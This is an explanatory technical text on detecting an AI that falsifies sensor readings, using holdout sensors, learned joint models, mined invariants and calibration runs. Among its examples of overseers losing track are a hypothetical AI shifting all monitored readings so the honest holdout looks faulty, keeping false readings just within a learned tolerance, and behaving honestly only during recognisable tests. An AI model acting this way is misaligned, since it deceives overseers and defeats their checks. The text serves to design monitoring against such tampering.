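The tank's mass balance misses equal changes to both flow readings, but an electricity meter on the outlet pump might reveal them, because moving more water takes more power. Power also depends on how high the pump lifts the water, how fast it turns and how worn it is, and a data sheet covers only some of this. An overseer with a few months of readings from the electricity meter and the outlet flow meter can instead look at how the two have varied together, without modelling the physics.

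A learned joint model is a statistical or neural model of how sensors vary together, fitted to reference data. Overseers need one when no usable law connects the readings, as with the vault's camera and its microphone. It can also replace a law that is too complicated to write down accurately. *Deep Learning based Covert Attack Identification for Industrial Control Systems* (Li, Ramanan and colleagues, 2020) uses a learned model for an electricity grid because a physical model of many connected power plants and substations has many parameters to estimate and often ignores how the grid changes over time.

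Another reason to learn the relationship from past readings is that something affecting it goes unmeasured, such as the water that households draw from a town's supply. Learning only partly helps here, because a model can predict the regular part of the demand from the time of day, but the rest ends up in the residuals and widens the tolerance. Any tampering in the reference data also becomes part of the expected relationship.

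### Regression on the monitored readings

Suppose the outlet's flow meter is the monitored sensor and the pump's electricity meter is the holdout. The overseers collect pairs of readings, *m* in litres per minute and *h* in watts, and find the numbers *a* and *b* that minimise

Σ (*hᵢ* − *a* − *b* × *mᵢ*)².

Suppose the fitted formula is *h* = 30 + 4*m*. The overseers find *a* and *b* from one part of the reference data, the fit set. They measure the residuals on another part, the threshold set, because a formula fits the readings that produced it slightly better than it fits new ones. If the residuals in the threshold set have a standard deviation of 1 watt, a three-sigma tolerance is 3 watts. An outflow reading can then be wrong by up to 0.75 litres per minute without triggering an alarm.

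The mass balance missed the case where the outflow meter shows 6 litres per minute but the real outflow is 8. In that case, the pump draws 62 watts while the formula predicts 54, and the residual of 8 watts raises an alarm.

A regression captures only the effects of quantities that varied in the record. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) fitted the level changes in several tanks to flow meter readings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working purification plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design runs for security research. For one tank, the inflow alone gave a good fit because the outflow had hardly changed. A formula without the outflow works as long as the outflow stays the same, but it can't reveal a falsified outflow reading because it doesn't use the outflow meter.

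When two monitored meters always rise and fall together, the regression may put nearly all the weight on one of them. The AI could then falsify the other with little effect on the prediction. Overseers can check for this by changing each monitored reading in turn and measuring how much the prediction changes.

### Kernel regression on stored states

With many sensors, the right formula may be hard to guess. Kernel regression avoids having to choose one, and engineers have used it to check instruments in nuclear power plants. The overseers store a set of normal states, each consisting of all the readings from one moment. When a new monitored reading arrives, they predict the holdout reading as a weighted average of the stored ones:

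*ĥ* = Σ *wᵢhᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, with *wᵢ* = exp(−*dᵢ*² / 2λ²).

Here *dᵢ* is the distance between the new monitored reading and the one in stored state *i*, and the bandwidth λ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Suppose the store holds five states, with outflows of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 litres per minute and powers of 50, 54, 58, 62 and 66 watts, and the bandwidth λ is 0.5. For a meter reading of 6, the stored state at 6 gets a weight of 1, its two neighbours get 0.14 each, and the others get almost nothing. The prediction is 54 watts, as before. A smaller bandwidth would make the prediction follow the noise in single stored readings, while a much larger one would pull every prediction towards the average stored power. When a reading is far from every stored state, all the weights are tiny but the formula still gives a prediction, so the total weight is worth recording with it.

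### Predicting one sensor or reconstructing all of them

Instrument monitoring often uses a version that reconstructs every sensor's reading at once. The distance then includes all the readings, so each sensor's own reading affects its prediction, and this changes what the residuals mean.

In the same example, the meter falsely reads 6 litres per minute while the pump draws 62 watts. If a difference of 1 litre per minute counts the same as a difference of 4 watts, the nearest stored state is 7 litres per minute and 58 watts, and it gets nearly all the weight. The flow reading is then about 1 litre per minute below its estimate, and the power reading about 4 watts above its estimate. The false flow reading has lowered the power estimate, and the genuine power reading has raised the flow estimate. Each sensor shows half of the disagreement, so the overseer cannot tell from the residuals which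 one is false.

A linear reconstruction has the form *x̂* = *Px*, where *x* holds all the readings and the matrix *P* comes from the reference data. An error of δ in sensor *j* shifts the estimate for sensor *i* by *Pᵢⱼ* × δ. For ten equally accurate sensors of the same quantity, every entry of *P* is 1/10. If one sensor reads 10 units too high, its own residual is 9 and each of the others has a residual of −1, so the false reading stands out.

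Now suppose nine of the ten sensors are monitored and the AI raises all nine readings by 10 units. Each falsified sensor has a residual of 1, and the holdout has a residual of −9. The holdout looks broken even though its reading is the only one that wasn't falsified, and a maintenance team that replaced or ignored it would remove the evidence of tampering.

Tracing an alarm to its source is hard in real systems. Li and colleagues point out that an attack on one part of a grid can raise alarms in several parts. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests a method that ranks sensors by how likely they are to be the source. One version of the method places a true source among its top three for the first two attacks in the SWaT record, but not for the next two.

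Reconstruction can leave the holdout's own residual just as informative. In the two-meter example, it halves both the disagreement and the ordinary noise in the residual, so overseers lose no sensitivity if they set the tolerance from the reconstruction's own residuals. However, they lose sensitivity if they combine all the residuals into one score. With 40 independent, normally distributed residuals, each divided by its standard error, the sum of squares averages 40 and has a standard deviation of about 9. A shift of three standard errors in the holdout residual would be a clear warning on its own, but it raises the average of the sum by 9, which is about the size of an ordinary fluctuation.

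For a holdout check, it is therefore usually better to predict the holdout from the monitored sensors and known conditions. A model of the full joint distribution, like the predictor in Wentworth's proposal, can still be useful. The overseer conditions it on the monitored readings to predict what the holdout should show, without using the holdout's actual reading.

### Autoencoders, recurrent networks and graph networks

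An autoencoder is a neural network that reconstructs all the sensor readings after compressing them through a narrow middle layer. Nijsse and colleagues trained one on stretches of ten consecutive readings. Each stretch contains hundreds of numbers, but the middle layer has only 24. To reconstruct its input from so few numbers, the network has to use regularities in the readings, including relationships between sensors. An alarm goes off when the reconstruction error exceeds the 99.5th percentile of the errors on separate clean data. The error is averaged over all the readings, so it can hide a mismatch at a single holdout.

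A recurrent network reads measurements in order and carries information forward, so it can learn delays and gradual responses. Li and colleagues combined one with an autoencoder to analyse 39 sensors in a simulated grid. The autoencoder compresses the readings, the recurrent network predicts the next compressed state, and the autoencoder's second half turns that prediction back into 39 readings. Another network uses the residuals and the readings to classify the situation as normal, an attack at a particular place or a fault at a particular place. The first two networks need only normal data for training, but the classifier needs labelled examples of attacks and faults.

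The attacker in this simulation controls one part of the grid and replaces its readings with what they would have been without the attack, but can't hide the effects on sensors elsewhere, which have the same role as holdouts. Li and colleagues warn that these effects may not clearly indicate an attack, because the attacker controls the most informative sensors.

Recurrent models can also predict accurately without learning how the sensors are related. The level in the example tank rises by 60 mm in half an hour, or about 0.03 mm per second. A model that predicts the level one second ahead can repeat the last reading, and its error will be tiny compared with the gauge's own error of 2 mm. Training will therefore do almost nothing to make it use the flow meters. An overseer can prevent this by predicting over a longer interval, or by leaving the holdout's recent readings out of the inputs.

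Graph networks represent each sensor as a point, connect sensors that seem to depend on one another, and predict each sensor's readings mainly from those of its neighbours. *PhaseNet++* (2026), for example, builds its graph from how closely the oscillations of different sensors are synchronised. A graph makes it easier to see whether a holdout is connected to the monitored sensors, though a connection does not prove that the prediction depends much on it.

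### Rules mined from logs

Operators of industrial plants often prefer rules they can read, such as invariants. An invariant is a condition that should hold whenever the plant is working normally, for instance that no water flows through a closed valve. Engineers can write invariants from the plant's design, or a program can search for them in the plant's logs.

Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, describe how such a search works. The program first turns each moment in the log into a list of simple statements, such as "the pump is on" or "the level is rising at the rate typical of filling". It then looks for rules of the form "whenever *X* holds, *Y* holds". If σ(*X*) is the share of moments at which *X* holds, the program keeps a rule only when

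σ(*X* and *Y*) / σ(*X*) = 1,

which means that the log contains no exception. The program also requires the combination to occur often enough, since a coincidence seen twice would otherwise count as a rule.

If a relationship between sensors holds on 300 separate occasions without an exception, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Readings taken a second apart are hardly separate, so an hour of continuous pumping counts as closer to one observation than to 3,600.

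Turning continuous readings into labels like "rising" or "high" also discards information, so a false reading that stays within the right label breaks no rule. According to Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, researchers at RWTH Aachen University count this step among three reasons why industrial detectors cover less than their vendors promise.

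### Whether the models learn how sensors relate

A detector can perform well on recorded attacks after learning only the usual range of each reading, without learning any relationship between sensors. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested for this by replacing the readings in recorded anomalies with values that hid the anomalies. Some replacements were plainly artificial, such as a constant value or random noise, and broke the correlations between sensors or a reading's normal pattern over time. Others were genuine readings from an earlier, normal period.

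They tested four published detectors. One compares a single SWaT level gauge with its own past. Two more ran on BATADAL, a simulated city water network with 43 recorded variables. One of these uses the mined rules of Feng and colleagues, and the other is a statistical model that predicts a pressure sensor's reading from its previous 20. The fourth, from *Learning from Mutants* (2018), uses the current values of three sensors in a simulation of SWaT and their values 100 time steps later. The table gives each detector's recall, the share of anomalous moments it flagged.

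| Detector | Original recall | After constant values | After replaying earlier readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level gauge against its own past | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Mined rules | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| One pressure sensor against its own past | 0.28 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Three sensors at two moments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The two detectors that watch a single sensor could not have detected a broken correlation. The mined rules do connect sensors, so their failure is more surprising. Erba and Tippenhauer traced it to the form of the rules. A rule that begins "whenever the pump starts" is never tested if no pump seems to start, and constant readings make the whole plant look idle. When they then altered only 4 of the 43 variables and left the other 39 genuine, recall still fell to about 0.01. This is a bad sign for a holdout check, which also relies on untouched readings to expose altered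 ones.

The number of rules that applied is therefore as important as the number that failed. Nijsse and colleagues account for this in one version of their check, which limits both how many rules may be inapplicable and how many may be broken.

The three-sensor detector withstood every artificial signal. It failed completely only when earlier normal readings replaced those from all three sensors, and these satisfied any relationship it could have learned. Recall was 0.77 when two sensors' readings were replaced and 0.96 when one sensor's were. A single genuine sensor was therefore enough to expose most of the anomalies, which is encouraging for holdouts, though a simulation with three sensors is far simpler than a plant with dozens.

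Erba and Tippenhauer also investigated the reason for this resilience. *Learning from Mutants* had trained the detector on normal runs and on abnormal runs produced by making small changes to the plant's control programs. A version trained only on normal data also withstood the alterations, so the abnormal examples weren't essential. When the detector used readings from one moment instead of two, constant values reduced its recall from 0.99 to zero. A version with only one sensor failed against every alteration. To withstand them, the detector had to compare several sensors and follow them over time.

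Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from their descriptions. They could not reproduce the published results for the mined rules on SWaT, though their version reached comparable results on BATADAL. It is therefore unclear whether the weakness they found affects the original to the same degree.

Learned rules can capture relationships between sensors when explicit equations describe them. Nijsse and colleagues made pump and valve records inconsistent with the flows, or scaled the flows while leaving the tank levels unchanged. Each reading still looked plausible on its own, but between 22% and 99% of the altered moments, on average, broke at least one rule, compared with at most 0.51% in untampered data. Rearranging whole blocks of genuine readings broke rules only where the blocks joined, so it went undetected.

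Overseers can run a similar test on their own model before relying on it by pairing each monitored reading with a holdout reading from a different hour. Both readings are genuine, but the pair is mismatched. These pairs serve as a positive control, a known violation used to test whether the check raises an alarm. If the residuals barely grow, the model has learned little about how the sensors relate.

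### What mined rules catch on SWaT

SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators in six stages. Its best-known record covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks on the running plant, which makes it a common test for learned relationships. Geumhwan Cho's *Attack-level failure analysis of invariant-rule-based anomaly detection in industrial control systems* (2026) audits all 36 attacks. According to Nijsse and colleagues, mined invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of them. The rest affected parts of the plant without suitable meters, or changed readings by no more than the normal noise.

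Nijsse and colleagues got similar results with five rules of their own and better results with nine. *INVARLLM* (2024) reports a much higher figure for rules that a language model proposed and a statistical test then checked against data. Some of these studies also used WADI, a water distribution testbed.

| Rules | SWaT attacks flagged | WADI attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mined rules in Cho's audit | 13–16 of 36 | – |
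| Nijsse and colleagues, smaller set | 12 of 35 | – |
| Nijsse and colleagues, larger set | 20 of 35 | – |
| Nijsse and colleagues, WADI rules | – | 3 of 14 |
| *INVARLLM* | 29 of 36 | 13 of 15 |

*INVARLLM* also reports no false alarms. Attacks are not counted the same way in every row. Nijsse and colleagues treat each unbroken run of attack labels as one attack, and consider it flagged if more than 1% of its readings break a rule. For a ten-minute attack with a reading every five seconds, two violations are enough.

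A broken rule can reveal tampering, but it can also result from normal operation that the reference data didn't include. In one recorded attack, the attacker made a tank's level reading fall by 1 mm per second while the metered flows were filling it, which clearly broke the mass balance. In another, the attacker turned off a pump, and water kept flowing because a standby pump took over. That broke a rule linking the first pump to the flow, but a routine switch to the standby pump during maintenance would break the same rule if the reference data never included that pump.

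### Physical law and learned model on the same data

Studies that apply both approaches to one plant disagree about which is better. Feng and colleagues report that their mined rules detected more than the rules engineers had written, and beat a model based on residuals at the same rate of false alarms. A comparison on a working water plant, archived by CPS-VO, an online library for research on computer-controlled physical systems, supports the view that neither approach is adequate alone. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Data-Driven Invariant Checkers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Maiti, Yoong and colleagues warn that plant logs can miss normal conditions. They tried five kinds of alteration and found that checks based on SWaT's design caught four.

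The tank balances of Nijsse and colleagues provide the most direct numerical comparison between a learned relationship and a physical law. Their program could use every flow meter in the plant to explain a change in a tank's level, although by conservation of mass only the flows through the tank's own pipes should count. Restricting the fit to those pipes lowered *R*², the share of the variation that the formula explains, by at most 0.005, so the program had learned almost nothing beyond the law. The data did supply the formula's constants, including an allowance for losses that no meter recorded.

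This suggests taking the form of the relationship from the law and the constants from past readings. Doing so would also help with the tank whose outflow hardly varied. The regression dropped the outflow, but the mass balance would keep it in the formula, because each litre that leaves must lower the level by a fixed amount, even if the logged outflow varies too little to show it. A falsified outflow reading would then leave a residual.

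A correct law doesn't make up for missing meters. In the WADI water distribution testbed, consumers draw water that no sensor records, and the program found no reliable mass balance, only rules linking pumps and valves to flows. In another testbed, built around a boiler and a steam turbine, it found three weak balances and no such rules, and the check accepted every reading.

### Why benchmark scores are unreliable

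Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. In Erba and Tippenhauer's tests, the pressure-sensor model still had an accuracy of 0.89 after constant values reduced its recall to zero, because it classified nearly all the normal moments correctly. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

F1 depends heavily on the counting rule. Under a rule called point adjustment, one alarm anywhere in an attack counts as detecting every moment of it. If an attack lasts 1,000 seconds and a detector flags a single second, the adjustment raises its recall for that attack from 0.1% to 100%. *SRLR* (2025) scores detectors with and without the adjustment on attacks against a system that controls the frequency of an electricity grid. The adjustment raises the F1 of one detector, OmniAnomaly, from 0.72 to 0.99. *PhaseNet++*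 avoids the adjustment because it overstates a detector's performance.

A detector's precision also depends on the proportion of attack data in the test set. About 12% of the readings in SWaT's four-day test record were taken during attacks, but *PhaseNet++* uses a test set in which 546 of 2,626 short stretches, or 21%, contain an attack. A detector that flags 80% of attack data and 5% of normal data would have a precision of 0.69 at the first proportion and 0.81 at the second.

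Long attacks can also dominate the total. One SWaT attack lasted ten hours and accounts for about two-thirds of all the attack readings that Nijsse and colleagues use. Their smaller set of rules missed it. They then relaxed their program's settings, which produced a larger set that caught it. This explains much of the rise from 10% to 82% in the share of attack readings belonging to flagged attacks. Nijsse and colleagues say they chose the new settings after seeing the miss. The 20 of 35 is therefore partly a result of tuning on the test, and an overseer facing a new kind of tampering would not have the same chance to adjust the settings and try again.

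How the data is prepared can change a result as much as the choice of model. Nijsse and colleagues' autoencoder at first reached an F1 of only 0.27 on SWaT. The dataset's chemical sensors had drifted between the normal record and the attack record, and a scaling error had inflated the importance of a few actuators that never changed. After they removed those sensors and corrected the scaling, the same kind of network reached 0.756.

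Urbina and colleagues, who designed the pressure-sensor model that Erba and Tippenhauer tested, proposed a measure closer to what an overseer needs. It compares the average time between false alarms with the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause in a given time. For the tank, this would be how many litres an AI could misreport each hour without raising an alarm, given a false-alarm rate that staff are willing to investigate.

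## Running a calibration under controlled conditions

The eight-hour check on the tank could miss 169 litres, mostly because either flow meter might read slightly high or low all day. The overseer can reduce this uncertainty by measuring each meter's error directly, but not by deriving the tolerance more carefully. Suppose the outlet runs into a container on a scale for 30 minutes. At 6 litres per minute, the water weighs about 180 kilograms, and a scale accurate to half a kilogram gives the meter's average error to within about 0.02 litres per minute. After the same measurement at the inlet, the eight-hour tolerance falls from 169 litres to about 44.

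A calibration run like this fixes the coefficients and also measures noise, because any scatter that remains when the flow and level are steady comes from the instruments. It also provides readings taken when the overseer knows the true values, which an old log rarely does. The overseer can open an unmetered drain at a known rate and check whether the residual grows by the right amount.

### Designing the run

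The overseer starts by placing the two sensors together or exposing both to the same known input. In a thermometer calibration procedure from NIST, the US standards institute, a technician puts the thermometer and an already calibrated one in the same bath and compares them at temperatures from −30 to 230 °C. A flow meter and an electricity meter can instead record the same pump while it fills a container on a scale.

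The run should cover the conditions expected later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Aging of Nuclear Plant Resistance Temperature Detectors* (1990) calls for at least three calibration temperatures, two near the ends of the thermometer's operating range and one in the middle. It limits extrapolation to 20% above the highest calibration temperature, so a calibration that stops at 300 °C can be used only up to 360 °C. It also lists nine thermometers that had almost no error in ice water but large errors at higher temperatures, so a check at one convenient point is a poor guide to the rest of the range.

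Inputs that usually move together have to move separately during the run. The power that the tank's pump draws depends on the outflow, but also on the water level, because the pump has less height to overcome when the tank is full. If the AI usually pumps faster when the tank is fuller, flow and level rise together in the log, and a regression can hardly tell which of them changed the power. When two causes have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of each coefficient is larger than it would be for unrelated causes by a factor of

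1 / √(1 − ρ²).

At a correlation of 0.95 the factor is 3.2, and offsetting it would take about ten times as many readings. In a calibration run, the overseer can try four pump speeds at each of three water levels. Pump speed and water level are uncorrelated across these twelve combinations, which include cases the log may never contain, such as a nearly empty tank at full pump speed.

The two records also need the same clock. Suppose the outflow jumps from 6 to 8 litres per minute and the clocks differ by 30 seconds. For half a minute the comparison pairs one sensor's new reading with the other's old one, and the residual is 8 watts when the tolerance is 3. The overseer can switch the pump off and on at the start and end of each session, then shift one record until the steps line up. If they line up at the start but not at the end, one clock is running faster than the other. This won't work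 where the process has a delay, as with the vault's lamps and its display case, because the shift would hide the delay along with the clock error. In that case, both instruments need a common time signal.

Calibration needs more than one session, however long, because some errors stay constant within a session and change between sessions. Suppose the pump's power readings have noise of 1 watt within a session, plus an offset that varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 2 watts. A formula fitted to a single session absorbs that session's offset, so its residuals show only the 1 watt of noise, and a three-sigma tolerance is 3 watts. Across later sessions, the residuals combine the absorbed offset, the new session's offset and the noise, so their standard deviation is √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3 watts, and nearly a third of the readings raise an alarm without any tampering.

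For the same reason, the overseer should assign whole sessions to either a fit set or a threshold set. Splitting individual readings at random would put neighbouring readings with the same offset into both sets, and the tolerance would again come out too small. The overseer should also keep some sessions out of both sets, including a few with staged violations as positive controls, and use them to test the formula and tolerance once both are final. If the test fails and the overseer changes the tolerance in response, those sessions have become part of the threshold set, and the next test needs new ones.

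Calibration work can disturb the instruments. *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, lists air trapped in sensing lines, valves left in the wrong position, and damage from pressure surges. It adds that more than 90% of the transmitters in nuclear plants stay within their calibration limits over a fuel cycle, which means much of this work brings risk for little gain. Recording a few minutes of ordinary operation before and after the calibration run would show whether the run had changed anything.

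### Low-cost air sensors beside reference monitors

Air-quality researchers have asked how long a calibration run has to last. A cheap pollution sensor produces a voltage or a resistance that also depends on the weather and on other gases, so its owners often place it beside an official monitor for a while and fit a formula. This is called co-location. Levy Zamora, Buehler and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying optimal co-location calibration periods for low-cost sensors*, kept five such sensors beside reference monitors in the Baltimore area for about a year. Their formula was

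reference = β₀ + β₁ × sensor + β₂ × temperature + further terms,

where the further terms might include humidity, another pollutant or the date.

They then checked how accurate the formula was when fitted to less data. For every length from 1 to 180 days, they picked 250 periods at random, fitted the formula to each, and tested it on all the other days. The table gives the median root-mean-square error for three of the sensors. Root-mean-square error is a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

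| Length of run | Fine particles (µg/m³) | Carbon monoxide (ppb) | Ozone (ppb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 44.9 | 4,870 | 721 |
| 1 week | 6.6 | 437 | 50.8 |
| 6 weeks | 3.4 | 98 | 15.8 |
| 6 months | 3.6 | 76 | 10.3 |
| *Median concentration, for comparison* | *7* | *199* | *32* |

A one-day run is worse than no calibration. It gives a carbon monoxide error more than twenty times the usual concentration, probably in part because the formula includes the date, and a slope fitted to one day is meaningless when extended over a year. Beyond about six weeks, the median result improves only slowly, except for ozone. Avoiding a poor result from an unlucky choice of period takes longer. The run had to last 108 days before all 250 periods gave the particle sensor an error below 4 µg/m³ and a correlation above 0.6 with the reference.

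Yet 22% of the one-week runs also met both requirements. Levy Zamora and colleagues compared a good week with a bad one. The good week had temperatures from −2 to 12 °C and humidity from 17 to 93%, and its formula had an error of 3.1 µg/m³ over the rest of the year. The bad week, in summer, had temperatures from 21 to 30 °C and humidity from 42 to 88%. Its formula worked reasonably well only in the summer months and had an error of 19.5 µg/m³ over the year.

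They measure this difference by coverage, the range of a condition during the run divided by its range over the full year. They recommend coverage of about 70% for conditions that strongly affect the sensor (humidity, for particle sensors) and about 50% for secondary ones such as temperature. Calibrations on the weeks with the widest coverage had errors between 3.2 and 3.7 µg/m³, as low as those using six months of data. But only about 1% of the random weeks, two or three out of 250, had coverage this wide, so the evidence that one such week is enough is weak. An overseer who can control the conditions, for example by heating a room or filling a tank, can create wide coverage instead of waiting for it.

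Coverage is an imperfect guide because it is measured separately for each condition. A week that goes from cold and dry to hot and humid covers the ranges of both temperature and humidity, but doesn't show which of them affects the sensor. Levy Zamora and colleagues suggest that comparing the full distributions of conditions might work better.

How far a calibration carries over depends on the same conditions. When the run and the test both fell within one summer, 70% of one-week runs met the two requirements for particles, compared with 40% within one winter and 22% over the whole year. The carbon monoxide sensor shows why a calibration from one season may not work in another. Temperature hardly affects the sensor below about 15 °C but makes it read too high in warmer weather, so a winter run can't reveal the problem. A summer run can, but it would miss the highest concentrations, because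 the peak was 773 ppb in July and 2,950 ppb in December. Two short runs in different seasons might work better than one long run, an idea Levy Zamora and colleagues propose for future work.

Each sensor in the study stayed at one site, so the study did not measure what happens when a calibrated sensor moves. Its results suggest that moving to a new site with similar weather and pollution would disrupt the calibration less than a new season at the old site, but that is an inference. For the vault or the tank, it would be safer to repeat at least a short calibration run after moving a sensor.

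### Sixteen thermometers in one reactor

Operators of nuclear plants can't easily remove thermometers to calibrate them, so they compare them in place, a method called cross-calibration. GlobalSpec's *Maintenance of Process Instrumentation in Nuclear Power Plants* describes this as periodic practice in most pressurised-water reactors, with the approval of US and British regulators. Operators bring the coolant to a uniform temperature, read every thermometer several times, and treat the average of all the readings as the true temperature. Each thermometer's residual is its difference from that average.

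The NRC report describes one run in which sixteen thermometers averaged 278.1 °C. Fourteen were within 0.3 °C of the average, and the other two deviated by −0.35 and +0.42 °C, which exceeded the plant's limit. Across seven plants, operators corrected or flagged a thermometer when it deviated by 0.11 to 0.30 °C, depending on the plant, and left it out of the average at 0.3 to 0.7 °C.

The report puts the method's uncertainty at between 0.07 and 0.32 °C. The electronics account for at most 0.01 °C, while unsteady coolant temperature contributes up to 0.10 °C and uneven coolant temperature up to 0.21 °C. Two pipes in the same loop once differed by as much as 0.5 °C while the plant was supposedly at a uniform temperature. A plant that corrects deviations of 0.11 °C is therefore probably adjusting some thermometers that are working properly, unless its coolant is unusually steady and well mixed.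 The largest error came from assuming that all the sensors had the same input, so an overseer who places a monitored sensor and a holdout in the same room or pipe should check that assumption first.

Some plants compensate for changing temperatures by reading the thermometers in order from the first to the sixteenth and then in reverse. Each thermometer's two readings then have the same average time. If the temperature changes at a constant rate, it shifts every thermometer's average equally, so the effect cancels when the averages are compared.

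The report also describes a laboratory test of the method, with about twenty thermometers in an oil bath at 300 °C. The test deliberately included one thermometer known to be unstable. It differed from the others by 2.75 °C, while nearly all the others agreed to within 0.05 °C. This makes the test a good positive control for a single faulty sensor.

Comparing thermometers with their average doesn't reveal a shift that many of them share, because the average shifts too. The NRC report acknowledges this but defends the method by arguing that ageing moves thermometers in random directions. An AI, however, could lower every monitored thermometer's reading by the same amount, which would make the holdout look faulty, as in the earlier example of ten sensors. Plants usually apply a correction to cancel a small deviation, and here that would build the tampering into the expected relationship. The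 solution is a reference that doesn't depend on the group. The report suggests including newly calibrated thermometers in the comparison, and a later project for the NRC considered a reference channel that technicians calibrate before and after each fuel cycle. For a holdout check, the AI must have no way to access that reference.

### Keeping the results out of training

A calibration run produces holdout readings, a formula that predicts them and a tolerance. If any of this reaches the process that trains the monitored system, the holdout starts to become a monitored sensor. The most obvious way this can happen is through a reward that includes the residual. It can also happen if engineers use the residual to choose between two versions of the system, or leave the calibration report among documents that later become training data. A system that has learned the tolerance can keep its false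 readings just within it. The people who run the calibration should therefore store the data separately and, when necessary, tell the developers only that an alarm occurred.

Even that fact is costly to pass on, because a pass after repeated redesigns is weaker evidence. A small calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose the overseers are equally unsure between two views of their own design process:

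| | Honest systems | Tampering that the holdout reveals | Tampering that fools the holdout too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good process | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Bad process | 10% | 60% | 30% |

Before any check, the chance that a system is honest is 50%. If the first system passes, the chance rises to 76%. If the first fails and a redesigned one passes, it is only 42%, because the failure made the bad process much more likely. After two failures and a pass it is 28%, and after three failures and a pass it is 25%. The pass always raises the chance of honesty, for example from 11% to 28% after two failures. This agrees with the commenter on Wentworth's proposal who thought that a few repetitions were tolerable.

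However, the calculation assumes that each redesign is a fresh start. If developers keep adjusting the same system until the mismatch disappears, the share of tampering that the holdout fails to detect can grow with every round, and the chance that the system is honest can fall below 25%. After an alarm, it is safer to find out why the system tampered and start again from a different design, with a new holdout if possible.

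### The Volkswagen diesels

A system may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is calibrating or testing it. The best-known case involves diesel cars, which US regulators approved by measuring their exhaust on rollers in a laboratory. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments into three cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. Their report calls the cars Vehicles A, B and C. An article from the researchers' university, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015), later identified the two with high emissions as Volkswagens.

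The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the laboratory rollers, Vehicle A emitted 0.022 and Vehicle B 0.016, so both passed. On the road, Vehicle A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and Vehicle B 5 to 20 times. Vehicle A's road emissions were roughly 30 to 70 times its laboratory result.

These ratios are meaningful only because Thompson and colleagues had calibrated the portable unit first. They fed it test gas at ten evenly spaced concentrations across its measuring range and ran it beside the laboratory's instruments while Vehicle B was on the rollers. The two sets of readings did not always match second by second, partly because the exhaust took different times to reach the instruments and mixed on the way. Over the full US test cycle, the laboratory measured 0.018 grams per kilometre and the portable unit 0.015. An error of about 19% can't explain a factor of 5,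 especially since the portable unit read too low. Vehicle B emitted so little on the rollers that the side-by-side comparison covered only low concentrations, but the test gas covered the rest.

The researchers also had to consider innocent reasons for the gap. The cars showed no fault codes, and the instruments ran from their own generator, so they drew no power from the engine. In Vehicles A and B, the equipment weighed about as much as four passengers, which could raise emissions somewhat. The road tests began with a warm engine, which should have lowered them. Hills had a large effect. On a trip of almost 4,000 kilometres, Vehicle B averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres per hour. Vehicle C met the limit everywhere except on the hilly route, where it emitted about 10 times the limit. Road driving could therefore push even a car that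 usually complied far above the limit, so the ratios alone do not prove that the Volkswagens detected the test.

Repeating the road trip in the laboratory makes the comparison fairer. WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) describes later tests in which the same group drove vehicles on rollers through a close simulation of their road route, using the same portable equipment. Average emissions on the road were still 3 to 20 times the standard. Because the speeds were similar and the instruments were the same, differences in driving can explain much less of the gap. Carder, one of the researchers, warned that an absolute comparison was impossible because the US had no on-road standard for such vehicles.

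In Volkswagen's case, researchers eventually found the cause in the cars' software. According to Intelex's *How Ignoring the Voice of the Customer (VoC) Reduces Customer Safety*, a software vendor's blog post and not an investigation, the software used clues such as a motionless steering wheel to recognize a test. The wheel can stay still during a test because a car on rollers doesn't need to steer.

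The software did not spoil the portable unit's calibration, because both instruments sampled the same exhaust and should have agreed whether or not the car was cleaning it. Overseers should prefer relationships in which the monitored sensor and the holdout respond to the same thing whatever the system does. A formula that predicted nitrogen oxides from engine speed would have been less reliable, because on the rollers it would have been fitted only to the car in its clean state. It would have left large residuals on the road, but overseers could not have told at once whether tampering or hills caused them.

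The case also shows a limit of clean calibration runs. If the AI in charge of the tank behaves honestly whenever it recognises a run, the readings still show correctly how the sensors agree without tampering, provided that it doesn't corrupt the recording itself. They don't show that the AI is honest the rest of the time, and neither does a third recording made under the same recognisable conditions. Overseers can measure how the sensors agree by taking the AI out of the run and working the valves by hand, but to find out what the AI does when it is in charge, they need holdout readings from ordinary operation, just as the researchers needed to test the cars on the road. Short sessions at unannounced times, with the usual settings and no visible preparation, give the AI fewer clues that it is being tested. Overseers can't be sure of removing every clue, because some are as easy to overlook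 as a steering wheel that stays still during a laboratory test.

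## Setting how much disagreement to allow

Even a well-calibrated relationship leaves a residual at every reading, so the overseers have to decide which residuals to respond to. They combine the residuals into a single score, choose a threshold above which the score counts as a violation, and may require several violations close together before they raise an alarm. A low threshold causes more false alarms, while a high one can let more tampering go undetected.

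In the pump example, the holdout electricity meter should read 30 watts plus 4 watts for each litre per minute on the outflow meter, with normally distributed noise of 1 watt. Suppose the overseers test this once a minute, or 1,440 times a day. The table gives four rules they could use to set how much disagreement to allow.

| Rule | When it raises an alarm | What its false-alarm rate assumes |
|---|---|---|
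| Multiple of the standard error | The residual is more than *k* standard errors from zero | Normal noise that averages zero and has a known size |
| Chi-squared test | The combined size of several residuals exceeds a threshold | The same for every residual, with known correlations between them |
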